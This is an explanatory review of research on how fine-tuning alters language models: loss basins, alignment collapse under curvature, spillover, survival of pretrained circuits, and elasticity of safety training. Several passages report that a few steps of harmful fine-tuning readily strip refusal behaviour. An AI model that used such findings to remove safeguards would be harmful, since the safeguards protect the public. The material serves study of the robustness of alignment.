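If models with a barrier between them use different mechanisms, training a model to put a barrier between itself and its original should change its mechanism. Lubana and colleagues built this into a method they call connectivity-based fine-tuning, which minimizes

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_t\,\bigl|\lambda - L_{\text{cue}}((1-t)\theta + t\theta_C)\bigr| + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \|m_k^{\text{cue}} - m_k^{\text{clean}}\|^2$$

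The first term is the ordinary loss on pictures without cues. The second term creates the barrier by pushing the loss on pictures with cues up to $\lambda = 1$ at $t$, a random point on the line, usually near the middle. In this term, $\theta_C$ are the original weights. The last term penalizes any difference between the network's average activations with and without the cue for each of the $K$ classes.

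The method nearly eliminated reliance on the box in CIFAR-10, as the table shows. It worked less well on CIFAR-100 with 80 percent cues, where accuracy was 34.6 percent without a cue, 69.3 percent with a matching one and 23.0 percent with a random one.

Removing one term at a time shows what each contributes. Without the barrier term, accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures with a random box fell only from 69.5 to 66.3 percent, so most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning remained. But on CIFAR-100, the network without that term followed the cue 95.1 percent of the time after the object changed, compared with 27.9 percent for the full method. On a third dataset, networks trained with the barrier term but without the term that compares activations sometimes learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated, so they still used the cue, though through a different mechanism.

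The method requires developers to know the unwanted cue and to have examples with and without it. This is a serious limitation for language models, because developers may not know which mechanism to look for.

### Basins that widen with model size

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) measures how far a model's weights can move before it stops working, which lines between models don't show. The paper covers several models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. All were chat versions that had already been through post-training, so the results describe the loss landscape around post-trained models rather than around models fresh from pretraining.

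For the typical-direction landscape, which they call "most-case", they drew a random number for each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They multiplied these numbers by a scale $\alpha$, added them to the weights and tested the model on general knowledge, math, coding and refusing harmful requests. As $\alpha$ grew, the scores stayed level for a while and then collapsed. The coding scores for Qwen2.5-7B show the pattern:

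| Typical change per weight | Coding score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

Random changes less than a third the size of a typical weight therefore destroyed the ability to code. The changes of under 0.002 that Yu and colleagues measured after supervised fine-tuning would be fairly harmless if they were random.

The basins were wider in larger models. Qwen2.5-0.5B had no clear flat region, and the 32-billion-parameter version's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's. Each plot follows a single random direction, but Chen and colleagues say that other directions gave almost the same curves. They also report a statistical test showing, with 99 percent confidence, that more than 90 percent of random directions leave the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B intact. They give the test's noise level as 0.01, which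 is hard to reconcile with their raw scores, where safety stayed constant only up to 0.001.

The flat floor of these basins depends on how Chen and colleagues measured performance. Their tests count each answer as right or wrong. If noise lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.9 to 0.6, the model still outputs it and its score stays the same, although the loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 0.51. When they used probabilities instead, the landscape was smooth and the flat floor disappeared. They argue that the basins reflect more than right-or-wrong scoring, because noisy models often reworded their solutions and still reached the right answer.

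It is unclear whether basins also widen with more pretraining. Chen and colleagues found that they did in a small GPT-2 model they pretrained themselves. Springer, Goyal and colleagues found the opposite in their study of overtrained models, but they compared separate runs of different lengths, which may explain some of the difference.

### The worst direction and the direction of fine-tuning

For the worst-direction landscape, Chen and colleagues used gradient steps to search for the direction that raised the loss most, keeping its length equal to that of a typical random direction. In every model, every ability collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted.

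Fine-tuning falls between these extremes. The researchers took the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, rescaled it to the length of a random direction, and tested the model along it. For the official long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B, moving in this direction was about as safe as moving in a random one. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, gave a narrower and steeper basin. When the model was fine-tuned for ten steps on harmful requests and compliant answers, safety collapsed quickly along the fine-tuning direction, while math, coding and general knowledge held up. The paper describes such harmful fine-tuning as nearly a worst direction, but its results support this only for safety.

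Chen and colleagues argue that well-intentioned fine-tuning damages a model no more than random noise does, because fine-tuning is meant to improve the model. The Alpaca result is evidence against this as a general rule. Still, they found some support for a link between the two kinds of damage. When they added noise to the weights of a small GPT-2 model during pretraining, the model tolerated more noise afterward and also lost less ability in later fine-tuning.

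They also prove a guarantee that covers every direction, including the worst one. Suppose a model scores $p$ on average when random noise of size $\sigma$ disturbs each weight. After fine-tuning moves the weights a total distance $\|\Delta\theta\|$, the average score under the same noise is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\Delta\theta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For the safety of Qwen2.5-7B, they use $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.003$. The guaranteed score then falls to 0.5 once the total distance reaches 0.0038. If each of 7 billion weights moved by only 0.0001, the distance would be $0.0001 \times \sqrt{7 \times 10^9} \approx 8.4$, more than 2,000 times too far. The guarantee is valid but says almost nothing about fine-tuning at realistic sizes.

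### Why random directions miss what gradients find

The same square root explains why a model can keep working after a large random change to its weights but fail after a small step in the wrong direction. In a space with $n$ dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically moves only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ along any one direction chosen in advance. For 7 billion weights, that is about 1/84,000.

Suppose a model has a billion weights and its loss is sensitive to movement in only ten directions. The curvature is 1,000 in each of those ten, so moving a distance $z$ along one raises the loss by $\frac{1}{2} \times 1000 \times z^2$. The loss is flat in all the other directions. A random step of length 1 puts about ten billionths of its squared length into the sensitive directions and raises the loss by about 0.000005. A step of the same length along one sensitive direction raises it by 500. A researcher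 could try thousands of random directions and wrongly conclude that the whole region was flat.

The gradient is largest in the weights that affect the loss most, so gradient descent follows the rare directions that random noise misses. These directions can improve the model as well as damage it. Chen and colleagues point out that a model in a seemingly flat basin can still have directions that lower its loss, and fine-tuning follows them. A wide basin under random noise is therefore good evidence that a model tolerates rounding errors and similar disturbances, but weak evidence that fine-tuning will leave its computation unchanged.

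### Curvature that bends fine-tuning toward alignment

Even if the first gradient steps avoid the directions that alignment depends on, later steps may turn toward them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyze how this could happen. (This is a different Springer from the one who studied overtrained models.)

They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which records how fast a model's output probabilities change as its weights move. For a small change $\Delta\theta$, the loss of an alignment skill, such as refusing harmful requests, is about $\frac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$. The analysis assumes three conditions:

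1. Low-rank sensitivity: nearly all of the skill's sensitivity lies in a few directions.
2. Initial orthogonality: the first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions.
3. Curvature coupling: as the weights move, the gradient turns toward those directions at a rate above some minimum.

The formal version of curvature coupling is

$$\|F^{1/2} P\,(\nabla g)\,g\| \geq \gamma$$

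Here $g$ is the fine-tuning gradient at the start, $\nabla g$ describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, $P$ keeps only the part in the sensitive directions, and $F^{1/2}$ scales that part by its effect on the skill.

A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows how the weights drift. Let the fine-tuning loss be $-x(1+y)$, and suppose alignment depends only on $y$, with an alignment loss of $\frac{1}{2}\lambda y^2$. Both weights start at zero. The fine-tuning loss at first falls only in the direction of $x$, so the first step leaves alignment untouched. But once $x$ is positive, raising $y$ also lowers the fine-tuning loss. With very small gradient steps, the weights change at the rates

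$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 1+y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x$$

Early in training, $x \approx t$, so $y \approx t^2/2$ and the alignment loss is about $\lambda t^4/8$. Doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. With $\lambda = 1000$, the loss rises from 0.0125 at $t = 0.1$ to 0.2 at $t = 0.2$, so the damage looks sudden although the weights move smoothly.

Springer, Lee and colleagues prove that this fourth-power growth is a lower bound on the damage early in fine-tuning whenever the conditions hold. Damage grows faster at the start, with the square of the training time, if the first gradient already points partly into the sensitive directions. The fourth-power law explains why a method that only checks or corrects the initial direction can fail later.

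The proof depends on strong assumptions. It treats the original model as perfectly aligned on the skill, models training as continuous gradient descent rather than Adam, and covers only a period of unspecified length near the start of fine-tuning. The paper calls the damage "structurally inevitable", but that is true only when the proof's conditions hold, and curvature coupling is the hardest of them to check.

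The main experiments only partly support the analysis. The researchers compressed each module's weights into a smaller space, estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers, and found that a few directions did dominate. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' answers from 1 to 5. To predict the damage, they calculated how strongly each model's total weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions.

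| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, all weights | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 random math problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Summaries of conversations | 2.15 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 instructions selected for harmful gradients | 3.68 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When the researchers trained all the weights, the overlap was generally higher for the datasets that caused more harm. However, it did not clearly distinguish the 100 selected instructions, and it did not correspond to harm under LoRA. The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but LLaMA did not become more harmful after LoRA training on math problems or summaries.

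None of these measurements tests the fourth-power law. Testing it would require tracking the damage over time or estimating the curvature coupling, which the researchers say takes too much computation. They also computed the overlap from the weights after training, so it cannot show whether the gradient pointed toward the sensitive directions from the start or turned toward them later. The experiments are reasonable evidence that a few directions matter disproportionately for safety, but they don't yet show that curvature causes fine-tuning to move along those directions.

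### Spillover from a small edit

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior on inputs that have little to do with its examples. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, calls this spillover and measures it as half the average squared change in the model's output on another set of inputs.

Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results, and fine-tuning on the input $(1,1)$ has to raise the output by 2. Gradient descent makes the smallest change that does this, adding 1 to each weight. The output for $(1,-1)$ stays the same, but the output for $(10,0)$, which is much farther from the training example, rises by 10. The effect on another input depends on whether it and the training example rely on the same combination of weights.

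For larger models, Awasthi and colleagues look at the directions in which the weights can move to change the outputs on the fine-tuning examples. They define the overlap $\gamma$ by taking the direction among these that affects the other inputs least. A unit step in that direction changes the other outputs by $\gamma^2$ on average, after squaring. Their result is that

$$\text{spillover} \geq c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

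where $r$ lists the model's errors on the fine-tuning examples before training, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the greatest effect that a unit weight change can have on those outputs, and $c$ is a constant. A model that corrects large errors has to move its weights by some minimum amount. If every useful direction also affects other inputs, those outputs must change too. The bound weakens as the number of examples grows, because a larger set is more likely to include a direction with little effect elsewhere.

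Small weight changes therefore cannot guarantee a contained edit. In experiments with a small attention model, penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights made them move much less, but substantial spillover remained when the overlap was high. This setup is far from modern fine-tuning, since the model had only one attention layer and trained for 80 steps before 50 steps of fine-tuning. The proof also assumes a squared-error loss and fine-tuning in the kernel regime.

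That last assumption makes the result useful for questions about structure, because the model's behavior changes widely even though its features barely change. In one experiment that Awasthi and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on outdated bird names led a language model to answer other questions as if it lived in the 19th century. This broad change does not show that the model built a new circuit for the persona, since a small shift in features that many answers share could have the same effect. The researchers present their theory as a plausible explanation of such cases and say that it still needs to be tested on language models.

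### From the same basin to the same computation

Staying in the pretrained model's basin does not establish that a fine-tuned model still computes its answers in the same way. Kirk reads the image experiments as showing that connected models use similar mechanisms, but Lubana and colleagues claim only that models with a barrier between them use different mechanisms. Their claim is a conjecture, which they prove for a simple network with one hidden layer and support with experiments.

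Two linear models can be connected by a path of zero loss and still rely on different inputs. Suppose two inputs are always equal in the training data, and the correct output is that same number. Weights $A = (1,0)$ solve the task using only the first input, and weights $B = (0,1)$ solve it using only the second. Every point on the line between them has weights $(1-t, t)$, which also give the right answer, so the loss is zero along the whole line. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such cases and expect connected models with different mechanisms to be possible mainly when the mechanisms are about equally complex.

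A further problem with language models is that their loss is an average over many kinds of text. Suppose one token in a million belongs to a reply to a harmful request, and fine-tuning raises the pretraining loss on those tokens from 1 to 5. The average loss rises by 0.000004, too little to notice. A test on the pretraining corpus would show no barrier even if fine-tuning had replaced the computation behind those replies.

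Fine-tuning could also add a circuit without leaving the basin. If the new circuit is inactive on ordinary text, gradually strengthening it along the line doesn't change the loss on that text. The pretrained circuits stay intact, and the model gains a structure it lacked. Conversely, a network can replace the heads in a circuit and keep the same mechanism, as some models did with their induction heads during pretraining. Two models that use different heads for the same mechanism might respond identically to every change in the input, and so count as mechanistically similar.

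A better test measures the loss along the line on inputs where the possible mechanisms give different answers. In the linear example, the input $(1,0)$, which never appears in training, gives an output of 1 at $A$, 0 at $B$ and $1-t$ in between. The image researchers did the same when they moved the box or replaced the object. For a language model, researchers first have to guess which mechanisms it might be using and write prompts that tell them apart.

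## Whether the original computation survives under fine-tuned behavior

In a small artificial task, researchers can choose a model's mechanism, fine-tune the model to do something else, and check whether the original mechanism is still there. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) did this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and instead usually adds what they called a "wrapper", often confined to a few weights or neurons.

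Their conclusion depends on how they define a capability. A model has a capability if a linear readout of the activations at some layer gives the right answer for every input in a given domain, so a model can keep a capability that no longer affects its output. If the pretrained model computes $f$, a wrapped capability is $g \circ f$, where $g$ is a simple transformation that fine-tuning adds after $f$.

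### Models whose original computation is known

For the simplest experiments, Jain and colleagues built a model directly instead of pretraining one. They used Tracr, which translates a short program into transformer weights, to make a three-block model that counts how often the letter "a" appears in a string. They then fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps to count "b" instead. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, the number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by a fixed amount, so the model could get every answer right by counting a's as before and adding that amount.

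The model used this shortcut. At a learning rate of 0.01, it was 98.3 percent accurate on strings with the fixed difference and 0.2 percent on strings without it. However, it still attended to the a's. In models fine-tuned on such data, setting a single well-chosen weight to zero raised accuracy at counting a's by over 60 percent.

When the strings had no fixed difference, the outcome depended on the learning rate. At 0.001, the model failed to learn the new task. At 0.01, it reached 98.8 percent and attended to b's as well as a's, and retraining at a rate of only 0.0001 restored the old count. At 0.1, it reached 100 percent, but retraining at 0.001 did not restore the old count. All these runs were the same length, so the number of steps alone did not determine whether the original computation survived.

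A second compiled model found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters in its first block and reading off one position in its last block. Fine-tuning it to read off a different position preserved the sorting only at a learning rate of 0.0001, and higher rates distorted it. Yet at a rate of 0.1, with a spurious pattern in half of the training strings, the model was about 97 percent accurate on strings with and without the pattern. It had probably found another procedure, which would be a deeper change than adding a wrapper around the original one.

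Compiled weights are unusually sparse, and Jain and colleagues had to add a little noise to them to make training stable. To study learned capabilities, they trained transformers with about 3 million parameters on strings from an artificial grammar. Markers at the start of each string told the model what to do, such as count a certain letter. In one version of the pretraining data, 0.1 percent of the counting examples asked for b's, and in another, 30 percent did. They then fine-tuned the models only to count b's. The table gives accuracy in percent after 200,000 steps of pretraining, for fine-tuning data with no fixed difference between the let 
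ters' counts.

| Pretraining share of b's | Fine-tuning learning rate | Counting a's after 1,000 steps | Counting a's after 10,000 steps | Counting b's after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 9.7 | 9.5 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.00001 | 48.9 | 10.2 | 99.8 |
| 30% | 0.0001 | 98.9 | 14.7 | 100 |
| 30% | 0.00001 | 100 | 97.5 | 100 |

Higher learning rates and longer runs did more damage to the model's ability to do the old task. The damage was smaller when the model could already count b's, which Jain and colleagues call a "strongly relevant" capability. They call counting a's "weakly relevant" because it gives the right answer only when the numbers of a's and b's differ by the fixed amount.

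Models kept more of their accuracy on the old task, counting a's, when longer pretraining had also taught them to count b's. With b's making up 10 percent of the counting examples in pretraining, a model pretrained for 50,000 steps counted b's correctly only 15.8 percent of the time. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, it was 10.9 percent accurate on a's. A model pretrained for 200,000 steps counted b's almost perfectly before fine-tuning, and it was still 85.3 percent accurate on a's afterward.

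The models had lost less than these accuracies suggest. In most settings, a linear probe could read the number of a's from a fine-tuned model's activations about as well as from the original's. The exception was fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001 after pretraining with few b's. Jain and colleagues ran their main tests at this rate and at 0.000001, so their general conclusion applies mostly to small learning rates.

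Deleting neurons gave stronger evidence, because deletion adds no new connections. Setting a weight $w$ to zero changes the loss $L$ by roughly

$$-w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Jain and colleagues estimated how deleting each neuron would change the loss on counting a's, then removed the neurons whose deletion should lower it most. In models fine-tuned on the fixed difference at a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore counting of a's, while accuracy on b's fell. Pruning can do more than uncover existing computation, since Radiya-Dixit and Wang had come close to adapting BERT to new tasks just by deleting weights. But they removed at least 1 percent of the weights, and deleting so few neurons leaves much less room to build a new way of counting.

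In one experiment, Jain and colleagues recovered the capability without changing any weights. They gave the counting task three different markers in pretraining and used only one of them in fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model could no longer count a's when given that marker, but it counted them perfectly when given either of the others, provided that b's had been common enough in pretraining. The researchers compare this to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to do something it normally refuses.

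### Revival by further training

Jain and colleagues also retrained the fine-tuned models on the original task. The ability to count a's returned within 100 to 1,000 steps when pretraining had included many b's, and in about 3,000 steps when it had included few. A comparison model that had first learned to count b's needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and learned only at the higher learning rate. Recovering the ability was therefore much faster than learning it for the first time when pretraining had included many b's, but only moderately faster when it had included few. The ability returned about as quickly even when fine-tuning had trained the model to give wrong answers on the original task.

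For a more realistic test, the researchers used 91-million-parameter models pretrained for 30,000 steps on TinyStories, a dataset of short children's stories. Each story came with instructions, such as to include a plot twist. They tried to remove twists by fine-tuning on stories without them. In one variation, they added the twist instruction to some of these stories, and in another they added it to stories with foreshadowing instead. They then trained every model, including a control that had seen no twists in pretraining, on stories with twists. The table gives the percentage of generated stories that a classifier judged to contain a twist, for the higher of two fine-tuning rates.

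| Earlier training | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twist stories removed | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Also twist instruction on stories without twists | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Also twist instruction on foreshadowing stories | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The model in the second row is the fairest to compare with the control because both started at 12 percent. It was well ahead after 30 steps, but the control had caught up by 3,000. The percentages are also noisy. Nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each is probably based on about 16 stories, and the difference after 30 steps may be nine stories against five. The loss on stories with twists is a more reliable measure. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached.

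After fine-tuning, probes could still detect twists in the models' activations nearly as well as before. But a model could keep its ability to recognize twists while losing part of its ability to write them.

### How leftover parts can speed up relearning

A capability that fine-tuning deleted entirely should take as long to relearn as it took to learn. Quicker relearning is therefore evidence that some of the original circuit survived, but fine-tuning could still have destroyed part of it.

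The two-part connection $u = ab$ shows how much difference this can make. Suppose fine-tuning has reduced $a$ to exactly zero and left $b$ at 1. The connection now has no effect on the output. If retraining gives it a target strength of 1 and all the data are relevant, it grows at the rate

$$\frac{du}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)(1-u)$$

This rate starts at 1, so the connection skips the long plateau near zero. It reaches 90 percent of its target in about 1.5 units of time. A connection whose two parts are equally weak, with a starting strength of 0.000001, takes 8.0, and one that starts with equal parts and half its target strength takes 1.1. A researcher who saw only the learning curve could easily mistake the broken connection for one that had survived at reduced strength.

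Jain and colleagues' controls lacked the capability from the start, so comparing a fine-tuned model with them can show whether it is relearning the capability or learning it for the first time, but not whether its original circuit is intact or only parts of it remain. Testing that would require controls with known damage. Researchers could destroy one part of a circuit in the pretrained model, such as the attention head that records the previous token in an induction circuit, and measure how long retraining takes to repair it. If a fine-tuned model recovered much faster than models with several different kinds of damage, its circuit was probably intact before retraining.

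Limiting the retraining data would also help test whether the original computation survives. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model answer 1,000 unrelated factual questions wrongly, and retraining on 100 of them restores the correct answers to the other 900. The 100 examples contain no information about the other 900 answers, so the model must have kept those answers in some form.

### Elasticity

Safety training in larger models also reverses easily. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) attributes this to "elasticity", a tendency to return to pretrained behavior under further fine-tuning. The paper explains elasticity by treating a language model as a program for compressing text. A token that the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so lowering the training loss means compressing the data better.

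A model of limited size cannot compress everything perfectly. Suppose it has to compress a huge pretraining dataset $D_1$, a small alignment dataset $D_2$ and a little new data. Compressing $D_1$ slightly worse costs many bits in total, while compressing $D_2$ much worse costs few. Ji and colleagues derive that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

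Here $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are normalized compression rates for the two datasets, $l$ is the amount of new data relative to $D_2$, and $\Theta$ means the two sides agree up to a constant factor. With 10 trillion pretraining tokens and 100 million alignment tokens, $k$ is 100,000. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less under the same force.

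The derivation assumes that the model compresses all the data together, so the order of training makes no difference. In practice alignment data come last, which gives them far more influence than their size suggests. LIMA's 750,000 tokens turned a text predictor into an assistant, although they would have little effect in a combined dataset of a trillion tokens. The result also depends on an assumed statistical distribution of the data, which Ji and colleagues name as the main limitation of their theory. And it concerns only the model's output probabilities, so it would hold whether the model had kept its old circuits or rebuilt them.

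In their main experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive movie reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The scores dropped steeply and then leveled off, which the researchers interpret as a return to the pretrained state. The early drop was steeper in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones, and steeper in TinyLlama checkpoints pretrained on 3 trillion tokens than in those pretrained on 2 trillion.

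Other explanations fit some of these results. Training on unsafe answers teaches a model to give them, whether or not an older computation returns. Springer, Goyal and colleagues found that the same disturbance to the weights does more damage after longer pretraining, so TinyLlama's steeper drop could reflect greater sensitivity rather than a pull in any particular direction. The strongest evidence for elasticity is that models given more safety training ended up less safe, which neither explanation accounts for.

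Ji and colleagues also tested whether moving a model back toward earlier behavior is easier than moving it forward. They saved three checkpoints during one pass of fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones (backward). The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. But every checkpoint had already had some fine-tuning, and the earlier ones may have given answers that were easier to predict.

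### Rebound in both directions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the same reversals without giving pretraining a special role. They define an alignment score as the probability that a model's answer is acceptable, and calculate how a step of supervised fine-tuning changes it. The change has two parts, a "driving force" from the training data and a "rebound force" from the model's current probabilities.

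In the simplest case, where raising one token's score does not affect any other scores, the rebound force is

$$-q\,N_+ + (1-q)\,N_-$$

where $q$ is the probability of an acceptable answer. $N_+$ measures how narrow the acceptable answers are, as the sum of the squared probabilities of their possible next tokens, and $N_-$ does the same for unacceptable ones. If every acceptable answer starts with the same token, $N_+$ is 1. If they start with four equally likely tokens, it is 0.25. With $q = 0.9$ and $N_- = 0.25$, the force is −0.875 in the narrow case and −0.2 in the varied one. It does not make a model drift on its own, because the two forces cancel when the training data match the model's own answers.

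Huang and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B toward either safe or misaligned behavior, then in the opposite direction. Models trained for safety quickly became unsafe, and models trained to give broadly misaligned answers recovered after a few steps on benign data. The researchers present this as a rebound in both directions. But it does not settle the disagreement with Ji and colleagues, because a misaligned model that becomes benign is also returning to roughly how it behaved before fine-tuning.

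Their results on varied data distinguish the two accounts better. They trained models for safety on four datasets that ranged from a fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on narrower data reached lower safety rates. They also lost safety faster during later training than models that started it at the same safety rate, even when the later data were ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. An account based only on dataset size does not predict this difference.

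Elasticity explains the result of a third stage of training least well. Huang and colleagues trained models in one direction for different lengths of time and then reversed the training. They chose checkpoints from the reversed runs whose scores were close to the pretrained model's, and trained them in the first direction again. Models with a longer first stage relearned faster, although all restarted from similar scores. The pattern appeared for safety, broad misalignment and the sentiment of movie reviews.

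Matching the scores is a partial control for the argument from revival, since a better starting score can't explain the faster relearning. The models must have differed internally, though an average score can hide differences between individual prompts. The experiment doesn't show whether the difference was a whole circuit, a few parts of one, or a small shift in many features. It does show that the effects of a short period of fine-tuning, like those of pretraining, can survive a later reversal.

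Huang and colleagues did not measure the two forces in real models, and they describe their experiments as consistent with the theory. The theory assumes a roughly stable kernel, so it can't describe fine-tuning that builds substantially new features.

### Capabilities that pretraining includes or leaves out

If fine-tuned behavior is fragile because it sits on top of pretrained structure, teaching the same behavior during pretraining should make it more durable. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, using models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters. They pretrained the smaller models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on text about music or on instructions, and then fine-tuned them on a different subject for 200 million tokens. For some models, they also mixed part of the post-training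 data into pretraining.

In one comparison, models were post-trained on 30 to 300 million tokens about music. Right after post-training, models with and without early exposure to music data during pretraining predicted this text almost equally well. After further fine-tuning on chemistry, those with more early exposure had forgotten less of the music data. The larger amount of music data does not fully explain this advantage, because it also appeared when every model trained on each music token exactly once. In that case, moving some of the music data into pretraining made the model worse at music right after post-training but better after the chemistry stage.

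Post-training in the main experiments continued until the loss on music stopped improving, for up to 2 billion tokens, or a fifth of the length of pretraining. This makes it less likely that the forgetting happened because post-training was too short. A test at the end of post-training would not have shown the difference in durability.

Feng and colleagues explain the difference with a two-layer linear network in which some features are active only on post-training inputs. Early exposure builds these specialized features, and later fine-tuning does not change them because its inputs never activate them. Without early exposure, post-training has to alter features that other tasks share, and the next round of fine-tuning overwrites the changes. A small share of early data can be enough to build a specialized feature. If the feature has strength 100 and 1 percent of the pretraining data involve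 it, its effective strength is 1, which may exceed the threshold for learning it.

In this theory, post-training can never build a specialized feature that pretraining left out, because the feature's connection starts at exactly zero. Real networks start with small random weights, so the theory exaggerates the difficulty of building one later. The experiments measured only losses, so it is still unknown whether early exposure gave the language models separate features of this kind.

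Developers can also leave a capability out during pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argue in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that filtering the pretraining data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into models whose weights are public. If the model never learned something, further training has to teach it rather than just uncover it.

The TinyStories control gives a small-scale measure of how much fine-tuning is needed to add a capability that pretraining omitted. Without any twists in pretraining, the model needed between 300 and 3,000 steps, the latter a tenth of its pretraining length, to raise its share of stories with twists from 44 to 81 percent. The model trained to ignore the twist instruction passed 44 percent within 30 steps. So a capability that pretraining omits can take much more fine-tuning to bring out than one that fine-tuning suppresses, but a comparatively short run can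 still add it. The control had also learned from its other stories how to describe characters and events, which are most of what a twist requires. Filtering would probably increase the fine-tuning needed by more if the remaining data taught fewer parts of the capability.

Distillation can produce a similar comparison without a second pretraining corpus. Researchers train a new network to reproduce the output probabilities of a model that has undergone unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to remove a capability. Because the copy starts from random weights, a suppressed circuit can pass to it only through traces in the outputs. If the two behave alike but retraining restores the capability quickly in the original and slowly in the copy, the original must have kept something that its outputs did not reveal. This method takes far more compute than fine-tuning because it trains a whole network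 again. It also can't show whether the whole circuit survived, since the original would relearn faster even if it had kept only parts of it.

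## Circuits in language models before and after supervised fine-tuning

Jain and colleagues could check whether a computation survived fine-tuning because they had chosen the task and, in some cases, written the model's weights. Researchers studying an ordinary language model don't know the circuit in advance, so they have to find it in the pretrained model, look for it again in the fine-tuned one, and decide whether any difference comes from a real change or an imprecise search.

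### Keeping track of what is in a box

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of which properties belong to which thing in a text. A typical prompt says that the apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, and so on for seven boxes, then ends with "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple".

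The researchers compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations that chatbot users had shared. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B were both fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B using LoRA and FLoat-7B by updating all its weights. The arithmetic models became much better at the box task, although it has no obvious connection to arithmetic.

The researchers found the circuit in Llama-7B by path patching, which replaces what one component passes to another along a single route. They took the replacement from a prompt with different boxes and objects, and kept the routes where the replacement most reduced the probability of the right answer. After pruning, 72 attention heads remained, in four groups. The first group reads the part of the list where the box first appears. The second works out the position of the object in that box, the third carries that position to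 the end of the prompt, and the fourth uses it to find and copy the object.

Another patch provides evidence that these heads pass on a position, not the name of the box or the object. Prakash and colleagues took the position heads' activations from a prompt with a question about its third box and inserted them into a prompt with a question about its first box. The model then tended to name the object in the third box of the second prompt.

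To test whether fine-tuning had preserved the circuit, the researchers kept the same 72 heads in each model and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. Guessing at random among the seven objects would be correct 14 percent of the time.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of full model (%) | Accuracy with the 72 heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66 | 66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67 | 65 |
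| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, LoRA | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored 1 percent at most. In the arithmetic models, the original 72 heads alone did better than the full Llama-7B, so fine-tuning had improved the computation they perform. The arithmetic models' remaining 9 or 10 percentage points depended on other heads. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in these models, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained almost all of the original 72, and the extra heads did the same jobs as the original ones. Some of the extra heads may already have helped a little in Llama-7B, because the pruning removed any head that contributed less than 1 percent.

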